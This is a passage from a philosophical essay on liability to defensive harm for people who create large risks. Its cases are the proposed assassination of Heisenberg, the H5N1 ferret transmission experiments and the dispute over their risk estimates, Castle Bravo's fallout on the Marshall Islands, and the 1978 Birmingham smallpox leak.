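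If there was a safe alternative, Heisenberg would have had grounds to object to being shot even if he was culpable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Quong and Joanna Firth argue that people who pose unjust threats lose only some of their rights, but keep a humanitarian right not to suffer serious harm that others can avoid inflicting with little sacrifice.

A defender's earlier choices may also matter. Suppose a man destroys his stun gun and then says he has no choice but to shoot his attacker dead. Jonas Haeg argues that we should hold such choices against defenders when the attacker is blameless, but not when the attacker is culpable. On this view, a state that had abandoned a workable agreement would find it harder to justify killing a sincere scientist than a malicious one. Critics of the 2026 war could apply this to the United States, which withdrew from the agreement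 limiting Iran's nuclear programme during Trump's first term.

The killing would also have needed a reasonable chance of success. Berg was to shoot if the German bomb was nearly finished, but the closer a bomb is to completion, the less it usually depends on a leading theorist. Tobey notes that engineers and technicians can matter more than scientists by then. Killing Heisenberg in 1942 might have done more to delay a bomb, but there was less reason to think that one was coming. Bethe said in 1993 that the kidnapping proposal might have made some sense when he and Weisskopf suggested it, but that by 1944 "it made no sense".

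If Heisenberg was liable and his death would have saved a city, killing him would have satisfied narrow proportionality, which concerns only the harm to him. But Berg would have been shooting in a room full of professors and students, in a neutral country, and any harm to them would have needed a lesser-evil justification. The deaths of the baby and the scientist's son in Iran need the same justification, since neither had lost any rights.

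All these judgments depended on facts that Berg did not have. The Allied physicists knew Heisenberg well, and several had studied with or under him, but they still overestimated his role in the German programme. When the feared harm is enormous, even a small probability can seem to justify killing. Suppose there was one chance in 100 that Germany was close to a bomb that would kill 100,000 people, and that if it was, shooting Heisenberg had one chance in 20 of preventing this. The expected number of lives saved would be

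0.01 × 0.05 × 100,000 = 50.

These numbers are invented, but they show how a killing can look justified even when there is a 99% chance that the danger does not exist. The calculation leaves out the ways the killing could make things worse. Historians still disagree about what Heisenberg was trying to do, and if he was holding the project back, his death might have helped it succeed. If that was as likely as his death preventing a bomb, the expected gain falls to zero. Tobey observes that when leaders fear annihilation, otherwise reasonable doubts about intelligence may seem irrelevant. That is a reason to demand better evidence when the stakes are high.

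If Berg had misunderstood a remark and drawn his pistol, he would have been in much the same position as the mistaken homeowner. He would have been liable to defensive harm on both the responsibility account and the moral-status account, unless Heisenberg had done something else to make himself liable to be killed.

The remaining condition is authority. Thomson thinks that when an attacker has lost the right not to be harmed, anyone in a position to act may do so, because the loss does not depend on who the defender is. Others hold that a person defending others also needs their consent, or at least must not act if they validly refuse. A government at war can claim to act for its own citizens, which gave the OSS a better claim than any private person would have had. But this did not give the OSS a right to use force in Switzerland, and it did not make Berg, who apparently had to decide alone,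 a reliable judge of German physics.

A private person has a much weaker case. Someone who kills a scientist out of fear for humanity has no authority to act for the people supposedly at risk, and nobody has tested the evidence or heard the scientist's side. In peacetime, that person can take the evidence to regulators, courts, other scientists or the press, so the killing would also fail the necessity requirement. Weisskopf and Bethe, who knew far more than Berg about what Heisenberg could do, took their fears to Oppenheimer. Half a century later, Bethe thought their proposal had already been outdated by 1944.

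## The ferret influenza experiments and the dispute over pathogen enhancement

Unlike the physicists who built the atomic bomb to destroy cities, the virologists who made bird flu more transmissible in 2011 hoped to prevent deaths. They worked in peacetime, in government-inspected laboratories, and never intended to release the virus. Their critics thought an accident could still kill millions. Because both sides published their calculations, readers can see in unusual detail what sincere researchers believed about the risk and what they assumed in reaching those beliefs.

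### Why two groups altered bird flu

By 2011, the H5N1 strain of avian influenza had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. There were few known cases because most of those infected had probably caught the virus from birds, and they rarely passed it on. Epstein (2025) recalls in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* the fear that the virus would evolve to spread easily between people while remaining just as deadly.

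Two groups set out to learn whether that could happen. Ron Fouchier led one at Erasmus MC, a medical centre in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison led the other. Each produced an altered virus that could pass through the air between ferrets, which scientists commonly use to study how influenza spreads in people.

Some experts had doubted that H5N1 could cause a pandemic, and showing that it could spread between mammals would strengthen the case for preparing for one. Both groups also wanted to find genetic markers of transmission, according to *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates* (2021). Health officials could look for these markers in samples from birds and patients, and respond before the virus had fully adapted to people.

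Fouchier alarmed many people by saying that he had made "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". Selgelid (2016), in *Gain-of-Function Research*, quotes this remark and also Paul Keim, a former chair of the US government's biosecurity advisory board, who said he couldn't think of a scarier pathogen. The board first recommended that the journals leave out details that might help someone make a weapon. In March 2012 it reversed its position and supported publication, voting unanimously for a revised version of one paper and 12 to 6 for the other. Both appeared in full that year.

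At first the argument was mostly about bioterrorism. Accidents received more attention after 2014, when American government laboratories admitted that they had shipped live anthrax by mistake, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus and contaminated a mild bird flu with H5N1. One group of scientists called for a halt to the creation of potential pandemic pathogens until there was an objective assessment of the risks. Another group, which included Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied that research on dangerous pathogens was essential and could be done safely.

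### Two estimates of the risk

In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014) estimated the danger by asking how often laboratory workers become infected, how likely one infection is to start a pandemic, and how many people the pandemic would kill.

For the first step they had two sets of American records, which use different units. The first set covers laboratories registered to handle especially dangerous microbes and toxins. It lists four infections in 2,044 laboratory-years at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, or about 0.2% per laboratory-year. A laboratory-year is one laboratory operating for one year, however many people work there. The second set comes from the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), whose own laboratories recorded three infections in 634,500 hours of work,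 or about 1% per worker-year of 2,000 hours.

Models of outbreaks suggested that between 5% and 60% of such infections would spread out of control. Past influenza pandemics infected 24% to 38% of the world's population, which was then about 7 billion. Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed that the virus would kill between 1% and 60% of the people it infected, the upper figure being close to the death rate in known human cases of H5N1. These inputs give a toll of 17 million to 1.6 billion. (The article printed a range of 2 million to 1.4 billion, which does not match them.) At the low end, a laboratory has one chance in 10,000 of starting a pandemic in a given year, and the expected toll is

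0.0001 × 17,000,000 = 1,700 deaths a year.

Like the 6,900 deaths calculated for Compton's gamble, this is an average.

Fouchier, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015), started from the same laboratory records but counted people instead of laboratories. About 10,000 people had access to the registered laboratories in each of seven years, for a total of 70,000 person-years. None of the infections was viral, so he put the rate below one per 70,000 person-years. He then lowered this estimate to account for the precautions at Erasmus MC, where staff are vaccinated against the virus, handle it only inside airtight cabinets, and take antiviral drugs and go into quarantine after any exposure. He concluded that his ten-person facility would see an infection that spread to someone else far less than once in 33 billion years. He called this risk negligible, comparing that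 interval with the Earth's age of about 5 billion years.

Fouchier considered the assumed death toll unrealistic but did not offer another, so the estimates of expected deaths below all use the same range of 17 million to 1.6 billion.

| Basis of the estimate | Unit | Chance of a pandemic | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered US laboratories | One laboratory for a year | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,700 to 1.6 million |
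| NIAID laboratories | One full-time worker for a year | 0.05% to 0.6% | 8,400 to 9.6 million |
| Erasmus MC | One person with access for a year | 0.25 to 3 in a trillion | 0.000004 to 0.005 |
| Erasmus MC | The ten-person facility for a year | 2.5 to 30 in a trillion | 0.00004 to 0.05 |

If we treat Fouchier's facility as one laboratory, his estimate of the chance of a pandemic is about 40 million times lower than his critics' estimate. Eight assumptions produce the gap when multiplied together:

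| Assumption behind the lower estimate | Reduces the risk by a factor of |
|---|---|
| Only viral infections count, and none on record means fewer than one | 4 |
| Ten people have access, compared with an average of 34 | 3.4 |
| Airtight cabinets, training and other precautions prevent infections | 10 |
| Vaccination prevents infections | 2.9 |
| Antiviral drugs prevent infections | 5 |
| Vaccinated and treated workers give off less virus | 100 |
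| Quarantine keeps them away from other people | 100 |
| A virus adapted to ferrets spreads less well in people | 2 |

### Which assumptions hold up

Lipsitch and Inglesby, in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”* (2015), disputed nearly all of these. They argued that Fouchier had removed the bacterial infections from the count but kept the years of laboratory work on bacteria, and that the factor of ten for better equipment and training was arbitrary. They also said the recorded infection rate already reflected vaccines and drugs for many of the pathogens, so reducing it again counted their benefits twice. They thought vaccination and treatment would make an infected worker five to eight times less infectious, not 100 times, and only if the drugs and vaccine worked against the altered virus.

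They also doubted that every exposure would be noticed. In three recent incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), staff had taken dangerous material out of containment, believing it was harmless. Precautions in the first laboratory do little to protect workers in the next one, who do not know what they are handling.

This objection is especially damaging because it affects several factors at once. Fouchier's two factors of 100 together imply a 10,000-fold reduction in risk. But if one infection in ten goes unnoticed, the infected worker gets no drugs and isn't quarantined. However well those measures work in the other nine cases, they cannot reduce the overall risk by more than about tenfold, though vaccination would still help somewhat.

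Fouchier's calculation might also contain an error that nobody has spotted, and Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg recommend including that possibility in any very small risk estimate. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that his calculation is badly flawed, and the true risk at his facility in that case is one in 10,000 a year, the lower of his critics' figures, then the total risk is at least one in 10 million a year. This is more than 3,000 times his highest estimate, and means 1.7 expected deaths a year even with the smallest death toll. That risk is not negligible, though very valuable research might justify it.

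The critics' figures are also uncertain. The infection rate per person in the NIAID records is roughly 170 times the rate in the registered laboratories, partly because many people with access to a laboratory seldom work there. Lipsitch and Inglesby called their calculation illustrative and accepted that it might overstate the danger if better-equipped laboratories were safer or if the altered virus killed fewer than 1% of those it infected. Fouchier was right that a facility with airtight cabinets should not be treated as average. He also pointed out that a decade of similar transmission studies had produced no recorded infection. That is mildly reassuring, but one would expect a decade without an accident whether the annual rate was one in 1,000 or one in 33 billion.

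If Fouchier's last assumption is right and a virus that spreads between ferrets may not spread between people, making it is less dangerous but also less informative about the threat to people. He anticipated this objection, arguing that animal models remain useful for basic research as long as scientists check the results before applying them to humans. That is reasonable, but it weakens the claim that the experiments would help officials to recognise a dangerous strain. Lipsitch and Inglesby noted that the CDC had sent teams to Cambodia after finding some of the mutations there. They saw no evidence that relying on these mutations as markers had improved decisions, because nobody yet knew whether the strains that carried them were more dangerous than others.

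### Safer research and people who never agreed

Even a small risk is hard to defend if safer research would do as much good. Lipsitch and Inglesby argued that the alternative to making a dangerous virus is to spend the same money on other influenza research, vaccines or surveillance. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' task force report, *A Framework for Tomorrow's Pathogen Research* (2024), adds that scientists had already found many of the important H5N1 mutations by safer methods, without making the actual virus more transmissible.

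Defenders of enhancement often say that no one can predict what basic research will lead to, but the task force replies that this is equally true of the safer study that would replace it. The task force accepts that harmless substitutes for a live virus sometimes give misleading results, and that some questions can't be answered with any safe substitute. But it thinks scientists use live viruses more than they need to, because journal editors and reviewers almost always ask for them. A researcher might therefore sincerely believe that a dangerous experiment is scientifically necessary when it is needed mainly to get published.

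In *The ethics of biosafety considerations in gain-of-function research*, Evans, Lipsitch and Levinson (2015) compare the people put at risk by such experiments with the subjects of medical research. The Nuremberg Code, which judges drew up after the trial of Nazi doctors, requires that experiments on human beings be expected to benefit society in ways other methods cannot, and that their risks be in proportion to their humanitarian importance. They argue that the same requirements should apply to research that endangers the public, even if it has no human subjects. Ethics committees had concentrated on research subjects and treated laboratory infections as a matter of workplace safety.

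The comparison is good, and in one respect the public is worse off than research subjects. A volunteer can refuse to join a drug trial or drop out of it, but someone in Jakarta cannot opt out of the risk from a virus in Rotterdam and has no vote in Dutch elections.

Selgelid, whose analysis the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) commissioned, responds to this problem with a principle of justice and a principle of democracy. Under the first, research is less acceptable if its risks fall on people who are unlikely to benefit, or if nobody would compensate them for harm. Under the second, decisions about research should reflect the public's values and willingness to take risks, and should involve other countries. Selgelid treats all eight of his principles as matters of degree, so a very important experiment might be acceptable even if it does poorly on justice.

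Requiring every person on Earth to consent would rule out almost all risky activity, including some vaccine research. It is more realistic to require that representatives of those at risk take part in the decision. The task force recommends something similar, since researchers and their institutions receive the grants and prestige, while the nurses and health officials who would deal with an outbreak rarely have a say.

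### American policy from 2014 to 2026

Influenza researchers had voluntarily stopped this work for about a year from January 2012. In October 2014, after the accidents in its own laboratories, the US government paused funding for experiments that might reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible through the air in mammals. Lipsitch and Inglesby reported that the pause possibly covered about 18 NIH projects.

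The health department ended its pause in December 2017, when it adopted a special review for such proposals. Its criteria included whether the new pathogen was a credible source of a future pandemic, whether the potential benefits justified the risks, and whether a safer method could answer the same question as well. Evans (2018), in *Ethical and Philosophical Considerations for Gain-of-Function Policy*, objects that the last criterion is too narrow, because an experiment on a different question might serve the same values. For example, if the aim is to save people from influenza, a vaccine study might do that without revealing how H5N1 adapts to mammals.

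In seven years, the department reviewed only four proposals under these rules. It approved two with changes, funded the less risky part of another and rejected the fourth. Yet in a survey that Epstein cites, 63 of 361 biosafety professionals said their institutions did research that might create enhanced pathogens of this kind. Either many of them misunderstood the definition or most of the research was not being reviewed.

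A new policy in May 2024 broadened the range of pathogens subject to review but dropped the requirement that they be a credible source of a future pandemic. Epstein considers that requirement the most important safeguard. Without it, scientists could propose to make a pathogen that would threaten no one unless it escaped from their laboratory.

In 2025, President Trump ordered the NIH and other agencies to pause or review projects that might involve "dangerous gain-of-function research", and to write stricter rules, which came out in July 2026. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that the government now refuses to fund seven kinds of research, including work that could make a pathogen more transmissible or better able to evade the immune system. The rules appear to cover all pathogens, and an independent board will replace review by the funding agencies. Institutions that break the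 rules can lose federal money and be barred from new life-science grants for up to five years.

Scientists had mixed reactions to the policy. Marc Lipsitch, who had long called for tighter control, said it might be both too loose and too strict. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall thought it was meant to frighten scientists away from infectious disease research in general. Forty projects that agencies had paused in 2025 remained on hold, and about half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Agencies had 120 days, until late November 2026, to issue detailed guidance.

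These policies can be justified without showing that virologists are liable to defensive harm. Scientists have no general right to public money, so a government can refuse a grant without claiming that the applicants have forfeited a right. Prohibiting privately funded experiments would interfere with scientists more seriously and would need a stronger justification. It would also need new legislation, which the Trump administration has said it will seek.

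### Liability before and after an infection

The causal and responsibility accounts both require a real threat. If neither ferret virus was ever going to escape, Fouchier and Kawaoka were no more liable on these accounts than the Trinity physicists were for the feared ignition of the atmosphere. But no law of nature ruled out an escape from a laboratory, so a virologist's liability on these accounts could depend on an accident as minor as a torn glove.

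Suppose a worker in such a laboratory has unknowingly caught an enhanced virus and is about to go home. A guard who knows about the infection can prevent an outbreak only by locking the worker in for two weeks. On the causal account, the worker is liable to be locked in. The worker is also liable on the responsibility account, because they chose a job that everyone knows requires special precautions. On the culpability account, a worker who followed all the procedures is not liable.

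The guard could probably rely on the lesser-evil justification alone, like the inspector with a whole town at stake. Erasmus MC enforces quarantine for exposed staff, so the worker may also have agreed to it when taking the job.

Someone who broke into the laboratory and wrecked it before any infection would have a much weaker justification. Critics of the ferret experiments wrote articles, joined advisory boards and lobbied officials, and within three years there had been both a voluntary moratorium and a government funding pause. Because these peaceful means were available, force would have failed the necessity requirement even if the researchers had been liable.

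Whether Fouchier was culpable depends on how he formed his belief that the virus would not get out. Given that belief, calling the virus one of the most dangerous anyone could make does not show that he was reckless. He published his estimate more than three years after he announced his results, much as LA-602 followed the Trinity test, so it is better evidence of what he thought in 2015 than of what he had worked out beforehand. But the precautions were already in place, and Fouchier (2015) also told another critic that Dutch and American government inspectors had audited the facility. He seems to have been overconfident about his numbers, but a person who takes extensive precautions, submits to inspection and answers critics in public is not obviously negligent.

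### Whether enhancing a virus is like careful driving

On Quong's moral-status account, careful drivers are not liable because driving spreads its risks fairly, harms people only as a side effect, and benefits everyone enough to make the risk acceptable. The ferret experiments plainly meet the second condition, because nobody wanted an outbreak and the researchers did not need one to get their results.

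It is less clear that the experiments spread their risks fairly. A pandemic could reach anyone, but the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists task force observes that pandemics have often harmed already disadvantaged people far more, while wealthy countries have received the benefits of research sooner. A virologist could reply that natural pandemics also hit poor people hardest, so they would gain the most if the research prevented one. This reply is good only if the resulting vaccines and warnings reach them.

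The condition about benefits is the hardest to meet. Almost everyone benefits from driving every week, whereas the benefits of enhancing H5N1 are mostly possible improvements in the response to a future pandemic. Whether the condition is met also depends on which practice one considers. A single experiment looks harmless enough as a small part of virology, which has helped to produce vaccines against polio and measles, but pathogen enhancement on its own has achieved much less.

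Helen Frowe thinks it is a mistake to look for the right practice at all, because only the good that a risky act may itself do can justify that act. In one of Frowe's examples, a surgeon can save a patient only by turning on a light, but a fault in the power supply creates a 1 in 100 chance that this will burn somebody else. The surgeon may turn on the light, but that does not entitle another person to take the same risk to light a hallway, even though both are flipping switches. Frowe also notices that Quong measures the risk of one journey but counts the benefits of all driving.

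This objection is convincing, and it matters more for virologists than for drivers. An ordinary trip imposes so little risk that even a small benefit may justify it. An experiment that might start a pandemic needs a substantial benefit of its own, and the benefits of the polio vaccine do not count toward it. Lipsitch and Inglesby apply a similar standard when they compare enhancement with safer research to determine what enhancement would add.

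If the analogy with driving fails, Quong could still exempt researchers whose evidence supported a lesser-evil justification. Fouchier noted that natural influenza pandemics have come about every 30 years. If each killed 17 million people, the average would be roughly 570,000 deaths a year. At the low end of his critics' estimates, a laboratory causes 1,700 expected deaths a year, so it would prevent as many deaths as it caused if its work reduced the natural toll by 0.3%. A lesser-evil justification requires the good to be much greater than the harm, but even a reduction of a few per cent is not absurd. At the high end, the laboratory causes 1.6 million expected deaths a year, more than it could prevent even if its work ended natural influenza pandemics.

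This justification is harder to sustain because safer research was available, and a lesser evil has to be necessary. If vaccine research would have saved as many lives, the ferret experiments were not justified even if they did more good than harm. Their supporters would have to show that the experiments could supply important knowledge that no other research could. The strongest candidate is the proof that H5N1 could adapt to spread between mammals. But Lipsitch and Inglesby saw no sign that this proof had changed official preparations, and some governments had already been stockpiling H5N1 vaccine.

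The evidence available in 2011 probably did not support a lesser-evil justification, although reasonable scientists disagreed about the benefits. If it did not, then on the moral-status account, Fouchier and Kawaoka were more like reckless drivers than careful ones, and they would have been liable if a virus had been about to escape.

### Who could pay for a pandemic

Frowe also objects that people may take risks with others for their own purposes only if they are willing to bear at least the foreseeable losses. If Bobby's brakes fail through no fault of his and his car hits Alice's fence, he should pay for the damage, and he cannot refuse on the ground that driving benefits everyone. Even if a pedestrian has no right that others refrain from driving, she may still have a right not to be killed by a car. On this view, a careful driver whose car endangers her is liable, and may not fight back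 when she acts in self-defence.

Frowe applies this only to self-interested risks. Paramedics and others whom we appoint to carry out our moral duties may be an exception. Virologists who take public money to protect public health have some claim to the same exception. But American and European agencies funded Fouchier's work, and they cannot appoint anyone on behalf of the whole world.

Suppose a laboratory had to carry insurance that paid $1 million for each death in a pandemic it caused, and that such a pandemic would kill 17 million people. If the chance of causing one were 1 in 10,000 a year, a fair premium would be $1.7 billion a year. On Fouchier's figures, it would be at most about $500 a year, which he could easily afford. But an insurer that accepted that premium would owe $17 trillion after a pandemic, more than any insurer has.

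A willingness to pay is therefore worth little, and no payment would restore the dead. Governments could promise compensation from taxes, the sort of arrangement Quong has in mind for abnormally risky activities, but a severe pandemic would damage the economies those taxes come from. Victims would also have to prove where the virus came from.

Researchers can take on some smaller burdens before anything goes wrong. They can pay for better containment, accept quarantine, wait for an independent review and stop if the review goes against them. On Frowe's view, a virologist unwilling to accept even these burdens would have little ground for asking strangers to accept the risk. But accepting them all would not fully meet Frowe's condition, because other people would still suffer most of the harm from a pandemic.

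### If COVID-19 came from a laboratory

COVID-19 shows how difficult it is to prove a source. It appeared in late 2019 in Wuhan, a Chinese city with a leading institute for coronavirus research. In 2025, Epstein found no definitive evidence that the virus came from a laboratory or that it spread naturally from animals. The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate* (2025) reports that most scientists still favoured a natural origin, while several American agencies, most recently the Central Intelligence Agency, favoured a laboratory origin with low or moderate confidence. The NIH has said that the coronaviruses in research it funded at the Wuhan institute were too genetically different to have produced the pandemic virus.

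If a laboratory was the source, someone might have caught either an unmodified bat virus there or one that researchers had altered. The difference would not matter on the causal account. Anyone whose work was about to release the virus would have been liable to the harm needed to prevent its release. The responsibility account would probably give the same result, since people who handle unfamiliar coronaviruses know that the work can be dangerous. The culpability account would require evidence of recklessness or perhaps negligence, which the leak alone would not provide. On Quong's account, liability would depend on whether the researchers' evidence had justified the risk at the time.

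No account would make them liable to defensive harm today, because harming them would not save anyone from a virus that has already spread around the world. Compensation and punishment would be separate matters. A leak in Wuhan also would not make virologists in Rotterdam or Wisconsin liable for threats they did not pose. But it would be evidence that such accidents are more likely than many scientists had assumed, and anyone who ignored that evidence when planning a new experiment would be more blameworthy.

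A natural origin for COVID-19 would support the virologists' claim that animal viruses are a serious threat, which their critics never denied, but it would not show that enhancement is safe. Imperiale and Casadevall (2020) concluded in *Rethinking Gain-of-Function Experiments in the Context of the COVID-19 Pandemic* that the pandemic had confirmed some of each side's arguments and cast doubt on others. Whatever its source, the pandemic killed about 27 million people by The New Atlantis's count, well within the range Lipsitch and Inglesby had used for an escaped influenza virus.

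## Two cases in which people were harmed: Castle Bravo and the Birmingham smallpox leak

As far as anyone knows, no enhanced influenza virus has escaped from Fouchier's or Kawaoka's laboratory. Two earlier projects harmed people who had no part in them. On 1 March 1954, Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test, dropped radioactive dust on Pacific islanders and on the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. In 1978, smallpox virus from a laboratory at the University of Birmingham, in England, killed a photographer who worked upstairs. The people in charge of both projects seem to have thought that outsiders were safe. They were wrong, and their moral liability depends largely on whether they were to blame for that mistake.

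### Why Castle Bravo was so large

Bravo's fuel was lithium deuteride, a solid compound of lithium and deuterium. About 40% of the lithium was lithium-6, which splits when a neutron strikes it into helium and tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses easily with deuterium. The rest was lithium-7, which the designers at Los Alamos expected to be almost inert. They overlooked a reaction in which a fast neutron breaks lithium-7 into helium, tritium and another neutron. The bomb therefore made much more tritium than they had planned, and the extra fusion released neutrons that split more of the uranium around the fuel.

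According to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014), the yield was 15 megatons, when the planners had expected 6. Los Alamos, whose ignition calculation had been correct, badly underestimated the yield. Exactly how and why it did so was still classified in 2014, so the standard explanation, lithium-7, is not fully documented.

Kunkle and Ristvet (2013), in *Castle Bravo*, argue that the unexpected yield mostly did not cause the unexpected fallout, although many accounts, including the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Castle Bravo* (2017), mention the two together and so can suggest that it did. Kunkle and Ristvet worked for Los Alamos and the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, so they were not disinterested, but they give good reasons. Eleven days before the test, the designers sent its scientific leaders an upper limit that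 allowed for a yield of about 15 megatons, and official policy was to protect people against the largest possible explosion. A bomb of the expected size would also have contaminated the nearby islands, because its cloud would have been almost as big. A 7-megaton test later in the series produced a cloud 45 miles across within ten minutes.

If Kunkle and Ristvet are right, the lithium mistake does little to excuse what happened to the islanders, because the planners had already allowed for a bomb that large. They were wrong about where the fallout would go.

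### The cloud and the wind

The planners expected dangerous fallout to come from a column of debris about 15 miles wide. They thought most of what rose higher, into the stratosphere, would stay there until it was too dispersed and too weakly radioactive to do much harm. Their main evidence was an earlier hydrogen bomb test, Ivy Mike, in 1952. Scientists had accounted for only about 5% of Mike's debris, and it seemed reasonable to suppose that the stratosphere had trapped the rest. But nobody had surveyed the open ocean for fallout, and the scientific director of airborne sampling had reported signs that some had fallen from the top of the cloud.

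The planners did not rely on this theory completely. They extended the period in which they counted fallout as significant from 6 hours to 12, and allowed for smaller particles than earlier studies had suggested. Even with these margins, their maps showed the inhabited islands as safe.

At a midnight briefing before the test, officers discussed Rongelap, an inhabited atoll more than 100 miles to the east. Their most pessimistic forecast had light, low-altitude winds blowing towards it. They decided to go ahead because they expected debris to take 12 to 15 hours to get there, just beyond the period they considered dangerous. The head of the cloud spread to about 100 miles wide and dropped pulverised coral coated with radioactive material, which was falling on Rongelap within about five hours.

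At the end of March, Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told reporters that the wind had shifted. The task force that ran the test objected, because its wind forecast had been off by only about 10 degrees at the altitudes that mattered, which was within the normal error. An unexpected wind shift would have been a better excuse for the harm than a mistaken theory about the cloud.

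The 64 people on Rongelap Island received about 130 roentgens of radiation, according to the first estimates. The limit for the task force's personnel was 3.9 roentgens. Many of the islanders suffered nausea, burns and hair loss, and Kunkle and Ristvet accept that the fallout harmed their health, especially the children's.

Ash also fell on the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*, a Japanese tuna boat with a crew of 23. The boat was outside the official danger area, which existed to keep foreign observers away and had little to do with radiation. Searches before the test had not found it. The crew developed radiation sickness, and the radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September. Some American doctors blamed his treatment, which included dozens of transfusions. Even if they were right, he was being treated for exposure to the fallout.

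### Whether the islanders' claims counted for less

The Marshall Islands were a United Nations trust territory under American administration, and their people had no vote in American elections. The bombs were too powerful for the Nevada test site, and a remote ocean site exposed fewer people, so testing there was not unfair simply because few Americans lived nearby. Its fairness depends more on how much trouble the planners took to protect the people who lived there.

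The Americans had put the population of the nearest inhabited atoll on a ship for three days before the Ivy Mike test, but they moved nobody before Bravo. Budgets were tight, the Mike precautions had come to seem excessive, and one planning document called for "every effort" to avoid evacuating islanders. Thomas Shipman, who led the health division at Los Alamos, had warned in 1953 that there could never be "any positive assurance" that fallout would miss inhabited islands. The task force therefore planned to evacuate people afterwards if necessary, but the naval command declined to set aside ships for this.

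Twenty-eight American servicemen were stationed on Rongerik, an atoll near Rongelap. Just after midnight on the night after the test, their superiors ordered them to stop work and stay inside metal buildings. Kunkle and Ristvet think that headquarters already had enough information to infer that both atolls would need evacuating. The people of Rongelap received no instructions until monitors landed there the next evening. Jabwe, the island's health practitioner, had closed the wells on his own initiative. The difference has a partly innocent explanation, since Rongerik had a radio and a radiation recorder, and communication failures delayed the survey flights that headquarters had requested.

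The commanders' decision not to evacuate Ailuk, an atoll with about 400 people, is harder to explain. They expected the islanders to receive a lifetime dose of almost 20 roentgens, and accepted this partly because they allowed the crews of aircraft that sampled the cloud to receive more. But those crews were volunteers who had learned about the risks. Two ships were available, and leaving on 4 March would have cut the islanders' exposure by about two-thirds. The commanders may have feared an accident. That fear would have been reasonable, since rafts nearly capsized during the evacuation of another atoll, Utirik, two days after the decision. But it is less convincing as a justification because there is no sign that the commanders would have left 400 of their own personnel on Ailuk for the same reason.

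Bravo fails several of the conditions that Quong thinks make careful driving permissible. The fallout was a side effect, as he requires, but the risk fell mostly on a small group who gained little from American weapons and had not agreed to the tests. The planners would therefore have needed a lesser-evil justification. They could have argued that the United States needed the bomb to deter the Soviet Union, which had tested a thermonuclear device in August 1953. But a lesser evil has to be necessary, and they could have run the same test with much less risk by moving people away for a few days. Firing without an evacuation was justified only if the evidence made fallout on the atolls very unlikely. If it did not, the planners would be liable on the moral-status account, because their decision could have been permissible only if the islanders had weaker rights than other people.

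Ailuk is the clearest case for this account because the commanders were relying on a measurement and an estimated dose, not on a mistaken prediction. If they accepted a risk for the islanders that they would not have accepted for their own staff, they treated the islanders' rights as less stringent. A broad reading of Quong's definition covers this.

Burri's responsibility account includes a condition of equal opportunity, which plausibly protects a poor driver who has no other way to get to work. Given the islands' political position, it gives less protection to Bravo's planners, who had far more power and better options than the people they endangered. Burri would also hold people responsible only for the kinds of danger that their duties of care are meant to prevent, so a careful driver is not responsible if the sound of the engine gives someone a heart attack. Fallout on inhabited islands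 was exactly the danger that the planners had a duty to prevent, so they cannot claim that the accident was too strange to count against them.

### The smallpox leak in Birmingham

Henry Bedson, head of medical microbiology at the University of Birmingham, studied smallpox and similar viruses, including some that seemed to have come from monkeys. The research mattered because smallpox could return if it survived in animals. The last known natural case had occurred in Somalia in October 1977, and the World Health Organization (WHO) was trying to reduce the number of laboratories that kept the virus. The WHO turned down Bedson's application for his laboratory to become one of its permanent smallpox centres, so he had to finish the work by the end of 1978.

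There had been warnings about the laboratory. In 1966, a medical photographer who worked in the same building caught a mild form of smallpox, and at least a dozen more cases followed in the region. The laboratory's head at the time expressed concern, but there is no record of a formal inquiry into the source. In 1978, WHO inspectors told Bedson that his facilities did not meet their standards, though they recommended only a few changes in procedure. Britain's Dangerous Pathogens Advisory Group had inspected the laboratory twice and allowed the research to continue.

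Janet Parker, a 40-year-old medical photographer, worked on the floor above. She fell ill on 11 August 1978, and nearly two weeks passed before doctors recognised smallpox. She died on 11 September and is the last person known to have died of the disease. Her mother caught it and survived. Her father died in quarantine, apparently of a heart attack. Bedson, who was also in quarantine, took his own life a few days before Parker died.

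A government-appointed inquiry led by the microbiologist Reginald Shooter found that Parker's virus matched a strain that Bedson's laboratory had handled in late July. The investigators thought the virus had most probably travelled on air currents through a service duct to a room where Parker often used the telephone, but they also considered contaminated equipment and personal contact. Some of the laboratory's staff had received no special training. Bedson had told the WHO that the laboratory's smallpox work had been declining since 1973, but it had risen substantially as he tried to finish before the deadline.

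The Health and Safety Executive prosecuted the university for breaching safety law. At the trial in 1979, the defence attacked the theory that the virus had travelled through the duct, and the magistrates found the university not guilty. Its barrister, Brian Escott-Cox, later suggested that Parker had somehow gone to where the virus was. The verdict did not undermine the strong evidence that the strain came from Bedson's laboratory, but nobody has established how she caught it, so it is hard to say which precaution would have saved her.

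### When a sincere belief in safety is blameworthy

In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), the mathematician W. K. Clifford imagines a shipowner who is about to send a ship full of emigrants to sea. He knows that the ship is old and has often needed repairs, and others have suggested that it may not be seaworthy. He talks himself out of these doubts by reasoning that the ship has survived many storms, that Providence will protect the families on board, and that it would be ungenerous to suspect the builders. He sincerely believes the ship is safe by the time it sails, but it sinks and he collects the insurance.

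Clifford thinks the shipowner is guilty of the deaths because "he had no right to believe on such evidence as was before him". He adds that the shipowner would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely. This second judgment is about blame, not liability, because if the ship was never going to sink, its passengers had no threat to defend themselves against.

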